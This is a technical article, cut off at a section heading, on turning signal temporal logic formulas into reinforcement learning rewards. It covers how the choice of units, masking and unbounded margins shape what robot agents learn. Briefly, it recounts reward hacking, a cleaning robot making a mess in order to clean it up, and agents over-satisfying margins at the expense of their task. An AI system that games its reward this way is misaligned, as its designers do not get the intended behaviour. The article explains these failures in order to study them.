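# Predicate scaling, unbounded margins and saturation in temporal logic robustness rewards

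## How a temporal logic formula becomes a reward

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "stay at least a metre from every obstacle" or "reach the charging dock within two minutes". A recorded behaviour either meets such a requirement or breaks it, and robustness is a number that measures how far the behaviour is from the boundary between the two. Engineers use robustness to test control systems and, in reinforcement learning, as the quantity that a controller learns to maximize. The value of robustness depends on choices that are not in the formula: the unit of each quantity, the range that normalizes it, and whether large margins count in full.

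Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the usual formulation, in which an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounting later ones.

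A hand-written reward is easy to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) repeats a well-known example in which a cleaning robot that earns reward only for picking up rubbish may learn to make a mess first and then clean it up. Researchers call this reward hacking. A logical formula is appealing because it specifies the requirement itself, while a hand-written reward usually specifies a proxy for it. But the agent still needs a number to maximize, so someone has to convert the formula into one.

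### Signals, predicates and margins

A signal is one or more measured quantities recorded over time, such as a robot's position or a car's speed. A predicate is a basic condition of the form f(state) ≥ 0, for example "distance to the obstacle minus 1 metre is at least 0". The value of f is the margin. In this example, the margin is 2 metres for a robot 3 metres from the obstacle and −0.6 metres for a robot 0.4 metres away. A margin has the same unit as the measured quantity.

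STL joins predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which apply over a time interval [a, b]. The formal grammar is short:

φ ::= true | f(state) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The other operators are abbreviations. "φ₁ or φ₂" means ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". A designer can also nest formulas, as in "always, if the robot enters the lift, it eventually leaves within 30 seconds".

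The idea of robustness for such formulas comes from work on a closely related logic. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined it as the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the formula's truth value changes. They also gave recursive rules that compute a lower bound on the size of that disturbance. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the rules for STL, and reinforcement learning researchers treat their version as standard.

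| Form | Everyday example | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | The robot is at least 1 metre from the obstacle. | the margin f |
| not φ | The robot is not in the kitchen. | robustness of φ with the sign changed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | The lid is shut and the speed is below 2 m/s. | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | The robot is in the lift or on the ramp. | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | The charge stays above 20% for the whole trip. | the smallest value in the interval |
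| eventually φ | The robot reaches the door within a minute. | the largest value in the interval |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | The lid stays locked until the robot is at the door. | the best value over all possible switching moments |

The robustness of "and" is the minimum over its parts because a conjunction fails as soon as its weakest part fails. "Always" also uses the minimum because it is an "and" over every moment. For "φ₁ until φ₂", the value at each moment t′ in the interval is the smaller of φ₂'s robustness at t′ and φ₁'s lowest robustness before t′. The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these values.

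For example, a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.5 metres of a door.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Obstacle margin (m) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Distance to door (m) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Door margin (m) | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 |

"Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.2, and "eventually" takes the largest door margin, 0.4. The "and" between them takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.2 metres, set entirely by the reading at 2 seconds. Parking closer to the door would not change it, because one margin alone determines the result, an effect called masking. The formula "stay a metre away until you are within half a metre of the door" gives the same robustness. Only the switch at 3 seconds has a positive door margin, so the result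 is min(0.4, min(2.0, 0.5, 0.2)) = 0.2.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Robustness is sound if its sign agrees with whether the signal satisfies the formula. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, state this as two implications, that the formula is true if robustness is above 0 and false if it is below 0. These don't cover a robustness of exactly 0. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, include 0 by defining soundness as "at least 0 if and only if satisfied", and Donzé and Maler also treat 0 as true.

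Positive robustness means the formula is satisfied and negative robustness means it is violated, but a value of 0 can be inconclusive if the formula contains "not". Suppose the robot stands exactly 1 metre from the obstacle. The predicate "at least 1 metre away" is true and has robustness 0. Its negation is false but also has robustness 0. For a sampled signal and a formula that uses only ≥ predicates, "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", 0 means the formula is satisfied with no margin to spare.

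The size of the robustness also matters. Donzé and Maler show that a formula that is true with robustness r stays true even if every margin shifts by less than r at every moment. In the trace above, distance errors of less than 20 centimetres on every reading would not change the verdict.

### Why true or false is not enough

A reward of 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "violated" would be simpler, but it would discard information engineers care about, such as how narrowly a signal satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it should rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it only "barely", and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 30 seconds. Two drives can both pass while one comes much closer to the limit. They study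 falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its formula, which requires knowing which of two passing drives is closer to failing. Violations also differ in degree. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the case of a driver who briefly exceeds a limit to avoid an obstacle, which would get the same yes-or-no score as ordinary speeding.

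Like a falsification search, a learning agent needs a graded score, but it tries to raise the score rather than lower it. Early in training, nearly every attempt fails. If a robot scores 0 whether it stops 5 metres or 0.6 metres from the door, the reward does not favour the better attempt.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a relative of STL whose operators do not require time bounds. A simulated three-joint arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding obstacles. With a reward made of a few fixed bonuses and penalties, it failed to learn a useful policy because it so rarely earned a bonus. A hand-tuned reward based on distances did roughly as well as robustness on an easier task with a single goal, but much worse on the three-goal task. This comparison should be discounted a little because it measured performance by robustness, which favoured the agent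 trained on it. The team's test on a physical robot does not have that problem. The robot placed bread in a toaster in all 10 trials after training on robustness, but never learned when to open its gripper after training on the hand-made reward.

### Where the number enters training

The most literal option is to give the robustness as a single reward at the end of the episode, when the signal is complete. Li and colleagues did this, as did Curry and Speranzon (2026) in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*. In one of their games, the agent must reach a green square during a set time window and never enter a red one, and its only reward is a number between −1 and 1 at time step 195. This reward is faithful to the formula but sparse, since the agent has to work out from one number which of nearly two hundred actions helped.

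A reward at every step gives more feedback, but robustness depends on history, and standard algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov property). *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to visit A and then B, and so must remember whether it has already been to A.

Aksaray and colleagues proposed an early fix in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). They let a window of recent states serve as the agent's state, and they replace the minimum over time with a smooth approximation:

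min(y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βy₁) + … + e^(−βyₙ))

To raise the right-hand side, the agent has to shrink the sum inside the logarithm. Each step can therefore contribute its own reward, −e^(−βy), and the worst steps dominate the total. Ikemoto and Ushio give this derivation in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022). The agent aims at the probability of satisfaction if y is 1 for satisfied and 0 for not, and at expected robustness if y is the robustness. Aksaray and colleagues bound the loss caused by the approximation by (1/β) times the logarithm of the number of windows in the episode. With β = 10 and 100 windows, the policy may fall short of the best expected robustness by up to 0.46.

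Another option is to keep the formulas short. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that the momentary robustness of a formula spanning a whole episode is a poor indicator of how the episode will end, so they prefer short formulas scored over a sliding window. *Video2STL* (2026) also rewards robustness over a rolling window of recent history, and uses a separate progress monitor for the long requirements.

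In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) found evidence that the history problem is serious in practice. They trained agents in five simulated control environments, rewarding the baseline agents at every step with the robustness of the signal so far. The baselines did much worse once the formula included a deadline (return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target), even though some of them had access to all 500 past observations. Their own method, which explicitly tracks progress through the formula, still satisfied the full specification almost every time.

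Finally, robustness can be one term among several. Most robots have a task besides obeying rules, which designers express as a reward for progress, speed or low cost. Varnai and Dimarogonas minimize a task cost plus a penalty on negative robustness, so positive robustness brings no extra benefit. Meng and colleagues add the robustness at the final time step to a weighted sum of rewards for approaching and completing subgoals. Ikemoto and Ushio treat the formula as a constraint and use Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the objective with an adjustable weight.

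Designers choose these weights by judgement and revise them. *ROVER* (2025) describes a case in which designers checked a driving policy against STL rules, then changed the balance between its task reward and a safety score. The share of runs that kept to the speed limit rose from 30% to 83%.

### A delivery robot choosing a detour

The later calculations all use one invented example. A delivery robot must pass at least 1 metre from an obstacle and arrive with at least 20% of its battery charge. It can choose how wide a detour to make. If its closest approach to the obstacle is 1 + d metres, its clearance margin is d metres. It arrives with 60% charge when d = 0, and each extra metre of clearance uses another 10 percentage points, so its final battery margin is 40 − 10d percentage points.

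| d | Clearance margin (metres) | Battery margin (percentage points) | Both requirements met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |

In STL the requirement is "always (distance − 1 ≥ 0 and charge − 20 ≥ 0)". Since the battery only drains, its charge is lowest on arrival, and the robustness of the whole trip is min(d, 40 − 10d). Every d from 0 to 4 satisfies the formula. This includes the two ends, where the robustness is exactly 0, because the formula contains no "not". A designer who trusts the distance sensor might prefer a small d and a fuller battery, and a more nervous one might prefer d = 2, but the formula alone gives no reason to pick either.

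An agent that maximizes min(d, 40 − 10d) will still pick one. At d = 1 the minimum compares 1 metre with 30 percentage points and returns 1, as if a metre and a percentage point were the same amount of safety. The designer has to decide how margins in different units compare. The designer also has to decide how much a surplus is worth, because at d = 1 the robot already meets both requirements, yet a slightly wider detour would still raise its reward.

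## How the choice of units decides which requirement counts

The delivery robot's reward, min(d, 40 − 10d), compares a clearance margin in metres with a battery margin in percentage points. The clearance margin rises with d and the battery margin falls, so the reward is highest where they are equal, at d = 40/11, or about 3.64 metres. At that value, the robot passes 4.64 metres from the obstacle and arrives with 23.6% of its charge, not far above the limit.

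If the battery gauge reports a fraction instead of a percentage, 0.6 instead of 60%, the robot, the obstacle and the minimum charge stay the same, but the battery requirement is now written "charge − 0.2 ≥ 0" and its margin becomes 0.4 − 0.1d. The best detour then satisfies d = 0.4 − 0.1d, which gives d = 0.36 metres and an arrival charge of 56.4%.

| d (metres) | Battery margin (percentage points) | Robustness with battery in percentage points | Robustness with battery as a fraction |
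|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 36.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 3.64 | 3.6 | 3.64 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two robustness columns always give the same verdict. Dividing a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, and it leaves 0 at 0. A minimum is positive exactly when all its parts are positive, a maximum is positive when at least one part is, and "not" only flips the sign, so the verdicts match for any formula, however deeply nested. But the columns rank the behaviours differently. d = 3 scores higher than d = 1 with percentage points (3 against 1) but lower with fractions (0.10 against 0.30).

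### Scale factors as exchange rates

Changing a unit is one way to divide a margin by a scale factor. Writing the battery level as a fraction instead of a percentage divides its margin by 100, and writing the clearance in centimetres instead of metres divides its margin by 0.01. In general, the reward is min(f₁/s₁, f₂/s₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the margins and s₁ and s₂ are their scale factors.

Suppose the agent can trade one margin for the other, as the robot does when it changes its detour. It can then raise the minimum of f₁/s₁ and f₂/s₂ by giving up a little of the margin with the larger scaled value to gain some of the other. No trade helps once f₁/s₁ = f₂/s₂, so maximizing the reward pushes the margins towards the ratio f₁ : f₂ = s₁ : s₂. The scale factors therefore make s₁ units of the first margin count as much as s₂ units of the second.

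For the robot, d/s₁ = (40 − 10d)/s₂ rearranges to d = 40/(10 + s₂/s₁). The scales affect d only through their ratio s₂/s₁, which is the number of percentage points that count as much as one metre.

| Percentage points that count as much as 1 metre | Best d (metres) | Charge on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 56.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 60% |

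A designer who measures clearance in metres and charge in percentage points has set the rate at one point per metre, probably without noticing. In the last row, clearance is in centimetres and charge is a fraction, and the robot keeps 4 millimetres more than the required metre. For every detour strictly between 0 and 4 metres, some choice of units produces it.

When the reward is the minimum of several margins, multiplying a positive margin by a larger number makes the agent aim for less of it, because that margin stops being the smallest sooner. This is the opposite of a weighted sum, where giving a term more weight usually makes the agent pursue more of it.

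When margins are negative, the requirement measured in larger numbers dominates instead. Suppose the robot starts with a low battery and would arrive with 10% charge at d = 0, and that passing closer to the obstacle saves charge at the same rate as before. The battery margin is now −10 − 10d, and no route meets both requirements. With percentage points, the best compromise is d = −0.91. The robot passes 9 centimetres from the obstacle and arrives with 19.1% charge, so it almost meets the battery requirement but badly violates the distance requirement. With fractions, the outcome is reversed, and the robot stays 91 centimetres away and arrives with 10.9%.

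The ratio rule applies only when the agent can trade one margin for the other. If a wall limits d to 0.5 metres, the clearance margin cannot exceed 0.5. With the original battery, measured in percentage points, the battery margin is still 35 at that distance. Once the agent has all the clearance it can get, it has no reason to save charge, because a route that uses another 20 points earns the same reward.

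Units also change how much measurement error Donzé and Maler's guarantee covers. After scaling, a formula that is true with robustness r stays true if the first margin shifts by less than r × s₁ and the second by less than r × s₂. At d = 3.64 with percentage points, the verdict holds for errors of less than 3.64 metres and 3.64 points. At d = 0.36 with fractions, it holds for errors of less than 0.36 metres and 36 points. This suggests setting each scale factor to the error the designer expects in that quantity. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres and the gauge by 2 points, the rate is 20 points per metre and the best d is 1.33 metres. Both margins are then about 13 times the expected error.

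### Masking in "and" and "or"

When the battery is measured in percentage points, the clearance margin is the smaller of the two for every d between 0 and 3.64, so it masks the battery margin. Two routes with the same clearance then get the same reward even if one leaves much more charge, so a learner that compares attempts gets no signal to save charge. A learner that follows the slope of the reward gets none either, because the slope with respect to a masked margin is zero. The battery margin affects the reward only once the clearance margin exceeds it, which happens at 0.36 metres when the battery is measured as a fraction.

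An "or" also masks requirements, because its robustness is the largest of its alternatives' margins. The alternative with the largest margin need not be the easier one to achieve. Suppose a robot must be within 5 metres of its dock or have at least 20% charge, and it can recharge only at the dock. It is 45 metres away with 15% charge, so the margins are −40 metres and −5 percentage points, and the robustness is −5. Driving 10 metres towards the dock uses 1 percentage point of charge, so the margins become −30 and −6, and the robustness falls to −6. The reward therefore discourages the only action that could help. Measuring the distance in kilometres fixes this, because the dock margin is then the larger one, and the same drive raises it from −0.04 to −0.03.

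Masking can also mislead people who read the robustness value. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 for 10 seconds or exceed 2700 engine revolutions per minute (rpm) within 30 seconds. In one run the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1000 rpm. The margins are 45 and −1700, so the robustness is 45. The speed margin can never exceed 50, so the car is about as far from exceeding the speed limit as it can be, but 45 looks like a narrow pass next to quantities in the thousands. Scaling each margin by its possible range corrects this impression.

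Varnai and Dimarogonas call masking the shadowing problem and point out that it occurs even when all the margins are equal. Raising one margin then leaves the minimum unchanged, although the agent may have made progress that it will need later. They designed a smoother replacement for the minimum that does rise in this case, and tested it on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions.

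The results are mixed. In successful runs, the new measure reached satisfactory behaviour 20–25% faster than the ordinary minimum. Given a weak initial hint about the route, both succeeded in all 25 runs. Without a hint, the new measure found a feasible solution in 60% of runs and the ordinary minimum in 84%. Both margins in this task are distances, so the experiment is evidence about masking in general but does not test mixed units.

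### One common factor, or one factor for each margin

The term "scale-invariant" invites a misunderstanding here. Varnai and Dimarogonas list scale-invariance among the properties that a robustness measure should have. They write A for whatever operation computes the robustness of an "and", and require, for every α ≥ 0,

A(αf₁, …, αfₘ) = α A(f₁, …, fₘ)

Their reason is that A should behave similarly whatever the order of magnitude of its inputs, which the designer may not know in advance. The minimum has this property. If every margin is a distance, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies all the margins and the robustness by 100, and the best behaviour stays the same.

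But scale invariance only covers multiplying every margin by the same factor α. Switching the battery from percentage points to a fraction rescales only the battery margin. So even though the minimum is scale-invariant, the robot ends up at 3.64 metres with one unit and 0.36 metres with the other.

Varnai and Dimarogonas's smoother measure has the same limitation. When all margins are positive, it is a weighted average in which a margin's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance above the smallest margin, divided by that smallest margin. With the setting from their experiment, the robot at d = 1 scores almost exactly 1 if battery charge is measured in percentage points and about 0.30 if it is measured as a fraction, which are the same values the minimum gives.

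Some measures fail even the common-factor test. One is the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, an earlier proposal that Varnai and Dimarogonas use for comparison. For two positive margins it equals √((1 + f₁)(1 + f₂)) − 1. Each bracket adds a fixed 1 to a quantity with a unit, so the 1 matters a great deal when the margins are small numbers and hardly at all when they are large. The measure is highest at d = 1.55 metres when the battery is in percentage points, but with fractions it keeps rising as d approaches 4, where the battery margin runs out. Switching from points to fractions therefore widens the detour, whereas the same switch narrows it under the minimum.

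Changing the unit can also flip the sign of the smooth approximation of the minimum that Aksaray and colleagues use. With β = 10, two margins of 1 metre give −(1/10) log(2e⁻¹⁰) = 0.93, close to the true minimum of 1. In kilometres, the same margins are 0.001 each and the formula gives −0.068, which has the wrong sign because both requirements hold by a metre. Units never change the verdict when the minima and maxima are exact, but a designer who smooths them has to choose β with the unit in mind.

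### Why a product does not settle the matter

Multiplying the margins removes the dependence on units in the robot example. The product d(40 − 10d) peaks at d = 2. With fractions it becomes d(0.4 − 0.1d), the same curve divided by 100, so it also peaks at d = 2. Any change of unit multiplies the product by a constant, which doesn't move the peak.

The product still contains an exchange rate between the two margins, but in relative terms. At the peak, increasing the clearance margin by 1% reduces the battery margin by 1%. A designer who cares more about clearance could square that factor, giving the reward d²(40 − 10d), which peaks at 2.67 metres whatever the units. The designer therefore still has to decide how much one requirement should matter relative to the other, even when the choice of units has no effect.

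Negative margins cause a bigger problem, because multiplying two of them gives a positive reward. A robot that gets lost, passes half a metre from the obstacle and arrives with 10% charge has margins of −0.5 and −10. Their product is +5, which beats the 3.9 of a robot that meets both requirements with d = 0.1. Ruling out double failures isn't enough to fix this. If the clearance margin is stuck at −0.5, a battery margin of 40 gives −20 and a battery margin of 10 gives −5, so the agent gets a higher reward by wasting charge. Early in training, when most attempts violate at least one requirement, a reward like this often favours worse behaviour.

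A sum of margins has no such protection against a change of units. With the battery margin in percentage points, the sum is 40 − 9d, which is highest at d = 0. With the battery margin as a fraction, the sum is 0.4 + 0.9d, which keeps growing past d = 4, where the robot breaks its battery requirement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that computing "or" with + and "and" with × does not solve the problem of mixed scales, and they doubt that any fixed set of arithmetic operations could easily avoid it. Multiplication does keep the robot's peak at d = 2 whatever the units, but this requires a single "and" whose margins are all positive. If the formula also contains an "or", adding the parts makes the result depend on the units again. If a margin is negative, the product no longer reliably shows whether the formula is satisfied.

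### Measuring the cost of a bad unit

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of units on falsification. Their motivating example is a car that must always be going faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4000 rpm. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness at each moment is

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

The rpm part can reach the thousands while the speed part stays in the tens. At 3000 rpm and a speed of 10, the result is 1000, and slowing to a standstill does not change it. Counting revolutions per hour would raise the limit to 240,000 and the result to 60,000. They note that most industrial requirements have this form, with a trigger and a response that must follow, so the problem is common.

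Their solution never compares the two parts. It treats the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide plays between trying them all and using the best one. Each subformula is a slot machine. In every round the algorithm picks one subformula, and a standard optimizer looks for an input that lowers its robustness. The payout is what they call the hill-climbing gain:

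(highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far

If the search has lowered the value of the rpm subformula from 2000 to 1500, the gain is 0.25. In revolutions per hour, the value falls from 120,000 to 90,000, but the gain is still 0.25 because it is a ratio and the unit cancels. The algorithm therefore favours the subformula on which the search is making progress, regardless of how large that subformula's values are.

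An "and" fails if either part fails at some moment, while an "or" fails only if both parts fail at the same moment. The algorithm therefore scores one part of an "or" only over the moments when the other part already fails.

They tried two rules for choosing the subformula. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the one with the best reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. The UCB1 rule adds a bonus for subformulas tried less often. For comparison, they ran Breach, an established falsification tool that minimizes ordinary robustness. All three used the same underlying optimizer.

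One experiment isolated the effect of units by multiplying one simulator output by a power of ten and adjusting the constant in the formula to match. It used 15 requirements for two simulated systems, a car's automatic transmission and a fuel controller. The rescaling doesn't change what a requirement means, so exactly the same inputs violate it. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 trials, over five variants of each formula with different thresholds.

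| Requirement | Factor applied | Breach | ε-greedy | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In third gear, speed is above a threshold (speed rescaled) | 0.01 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| | 10 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 28.2 |
| | 1000 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| Speed is below a threshold and rpm is below 4780 (speed rescaled) | 0.01 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 11.2 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| | 10 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
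| | 1000 | 0.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| In one controller mode, the fuel mixture error is below a threshold (error rescaled) | 1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| | 10 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| | 100 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| | 1000 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 15.0 |

On the requirement that limits speed and rpm, changing only the unit of speed takes Breach from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The UCB1 version stays between 27.6 and 29.4. Across all the rescaled requirements, it succeeded significantly more often than Breach. It also had a higher average than Breach on each of 11 groups of requirements in their original units, which suggests that a good choice of subformula helps even without rescaling.

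Breach still outperformed the bandits in some cases. When the factor of 0.01 happened to suit the search, Breach was slightly more successful than either bandit. On the third-gear requirement it was also faster, averaging 57 seconds, against 80 for UCB1 and 119 for ε-greedy. On the fuel requirement with a factor of 10, ε-greedy did clearly worse than Breach. The bandit method also handles only two subformulas joined by one "and" or "or".

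### Equal magnitudes can make things worse

Bringing all the signals to the same order of magnitude is the obvious remedy, but it can make Breach less successful, as Zhang and colleagues found using data they already had. In the requirement that limits both speed and rpm, speed is roughly ten times smaller, so multiplying it by 10 makes the numbers comparable, for example "speed below 1350 and rpm below 4780". Breach's average success then fell from 11.2 to 0.4. The paper compares the 0.4 with an original average of 14.1, which includes three easier variants that were not part of the rescaled set, but success falls sharply from either baseline.

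Monitoring showed that Breach's search was pushing the engine toward speeds above 4780 rpm, which this car cannot reach. The requirement can be broken only by exceeding the speed limit. At the original scale with a speed limit of 135, the speed margin is at most 135, so the rpm margin can mask it only when the engine is within 135 rpm of its limit. Multiplying speed by 10 widens that zone to 1350 rpm. With speed multiplied by 1000, the speed margin is the smaller one only when the car is within 5 units of its speed limit. A factor of 0.01 instead keeps the search on speed almost all the time, which explains Breach's 29.6 successes.

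The most lopsided scale worked best because it happened to emphasize the requirement that the car could break. Requirements with equal magnitudes can differ in difficulty, so a designer who rescales by size alone cannot tell which one will be the bottleneck. *On the Effectiveness of Signal Rescaling in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping team, also found that naive rescaling does not solve the problem.

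### From falsification to training

Raising the robustness of φ, as training does, is the same as lowering the robustness of "not φ", as falsification does. A falsification tool that finds a violation of "not φ" has therefore found a behaviour that satisfies φ. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, use this connection to search for inputs that satisfy several, often conflicting, requirements at once, and they encounter the same scale problem.

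"And" and "or" swap roles between falsification, which tries to break a requirement, and training, which tries to satisfy it. Breach got stuck on the half of an "and" that it could not break. An agent in training can likewise get stuck on an alternative of an "or" that it cannot achieve, like the robot that tries to preserve its charge instead of driving to the dock. An agent that has to satisfy an "and" must succeed on both parts at once, as must a search that has to break an "or". Neither can simply concentrate on one part and forget the other, which is why Zhang and colleagues needed the extra restriction to certain moments. Methods that rank requirements or keep them apart during training face the same difficulty.

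The success rates from falsification do not carry over to training. A falsification search looks for one bad input to a fixed system, while training has to produce a policy that handles many situations. The search also stops once the robustness drops below 0, whereas a learning agent continues after it has met the requirement. The difference between 3.64 metres and 0.36 metres arises entirely where the requirement is already met. The falsification results are good evidence that a masked margin gives an optimizer no signal, but they provide no evidence about how much surplus a trained agent will end up with.

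There is less direct evidence from training. Li and colleagues had to deal with mixed units in their toast-placing robot, whose hand positions were measured in metres and whose gripper position ran from 0 (closed) to 100. A hand that misses by 10 centimetres has a margin of −0.1, while a gripper that is 40 units from where it should be has a margin of −40. As long as the gripper is that far off, no movement of the hand can affect the minimum. The researchers rescaled the gripper margins to match the others, so that training would treat all parts of the formula equally.

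They regard the minimum as a strength of the reward because it directs the agent to whichever subtask is currently the bottleneck. But they warn that it makes the reward "susceptible to scaling". If one part of the formula varies on a different scale, the agent may work only on that part and fail to improve the others. They normalized by hand and left automatic or adaptive normalization to future work.

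Their comparison included no run without the normalization, so the robot's 10 successes in 10 trials were all with the rescaled reward, and we don't know how the raw reward would have done. The robustness reward also has coefficients like those in the hand-made reward, but they are harder to see because they are implicit in the units of the predicates. This weakens one of their arguments against the hand-made reward, that its behaviour depended heavily on the relative size of three hand-tuned coefficients.

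## What an unbounded margin pays the agent to do

Suppose the delivery robot's distance sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre. A clearance margin of 0.5 metres is then enough, and the robot arrives with 55% charge. But with the battery measured in percentage points, the reward min(d, 40 − 10d) keeps rising until d = 3.64. The trained robot therefore keeps 3.14 metres more clearance than it needs, which uses 31 percentage points of charge. This is over-satisfaction, which means raising a margin beyond what the designer needs, to the detriment of the task. The amount of over-satisfaction depends on what else is in the reward.

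### Surplus inside a minimum

In a pure minimum, extra clearance raises robustness only while clearance is the smallest term. The battery margin ends the robot's incentive to gain clearance at 3.64 metres, and other margins can end it much sooner because they have a maximum value. Varnai and Dimarogonas use circular goal regions of radius 0.2, with a margin of 0.2 minus the distance to the centre, so the margin is at most 0.2, even at the exact centre. If the delivery robot had to clear the obstacle and also park inside a circle of radius 0.2 metres, its robustness could never exceed 0.2, and clearance beyond 0.2 metres would not increase it.

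Such a ceiling removes the incentive for surplus margin but does not penalise it. A robot that clears the obstacle by 0.2 metres and one that clears it by 3 metres receive the same reward if both park perfectly, so the reward does not favour the shorter route. The ceiling also depends on units. If the designer measures the parking error in centimetres and clearance in metres, the ceiling becomes 20, and extra clearance can increase the reward until clearance reaches 20 metres.

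Many safety margins have no useful upper bound. Only the size of the room limits the distance to an obstacle, and the margin on a speed limit is largest when the car stands still. When such a margin is the only term, or the smallest term whatever the agent does, any increase in it raises the agent's reward.

Singh and Saha (2025) point out in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* that safety is often the smallest term in walking tasks. They trained simulated robots to move forward without falling, and scored robustness at every step over a short stretch of recent history. Their humanoid had to exceed 0.5 metres per second at some point in each stretch and always keep its height between 1 and 2 metres. The speed margin can keep growing, but the height margin peaks at 0.5, when the height is 1.5 metres. Once the humanoid's best speed in a stretch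 passes 1 metre per second, height alone sets the reward, and the agent can increase it only by keeping its body closer to 1.5 metres.

The humanoid trained on the minimum covered 6.66 metres per episode. The one trained on Singh and Saha's own measure, which averages the margins and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the largest and the smallest, covered 26.79 metres. Both stayed safe in at least 99 of 100 episodes. The first agent covered about a quarter of the distance, yet its average robustness under the ordinary minimum was only 0.01 higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.27.

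Over-satisfaction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same experiments, a simulated cheetah with no safety requirement still travelled much less far under the minimum than under the new measure (308 metres against 542). The two measures also combine time steps differently, and one may be easier to learn from. The slow humanoid didn't break any rule either, since its formula required only 0.5 metres per second.

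### Surplus next to a task reward

A separate task reward that penalises detours may not solve the problem. Suppose the only requirement is to stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle, and each metre of detour reduces the task reward by 0.3 but adds 1 to the margin. A detour of d metres then raises the total reward by d − 0.3d = 0.7d. Since every extra metre adds the same 0.7, the agent takes the widest detour available, which is 6 metres if the hall allows 6.

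Reducing the weight w on robustness does not produce a moderate detour. The total is (w − 0.3)d, so the widest detour still scores highest whenever w is above 0.3. When w is below 0.3, the total rises as d shrinks and keeps rising past d = 0. If passing closer still saves 0.3 per metre there, the agent drives straight through the forbidden zone.

The agent chooses a moderate detour only if the total reward is nonlinear in d. If the penalty for the detour is 0.1d² instead of 0.3d, the total wd − 0.1d² peaks at d = 5w, so a weight of 0.2 gives 1 metre of surplus and a weight of 1 gives 5. A second requirement can also make the total nonlinear. With the battery requirement measured in percentage points, the total min(d, 40 − 10d) − 0.3d still peaks at 3.64 metres, and it would peak there for any penalty below 1 per metre.

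*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) proposes an objective of this kind, robustness minus a weighted cost, and requires robustness to stay positive. This requirement rules out driving through the forbidden zone even when the weight on robustness is low, but it doesn't prevent the widest detour. The experiments set the weight on cost to 0 to make differences between robustness measures stand out, so they don't show how much the surplus would have added to the cost.

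### Surplus in an average

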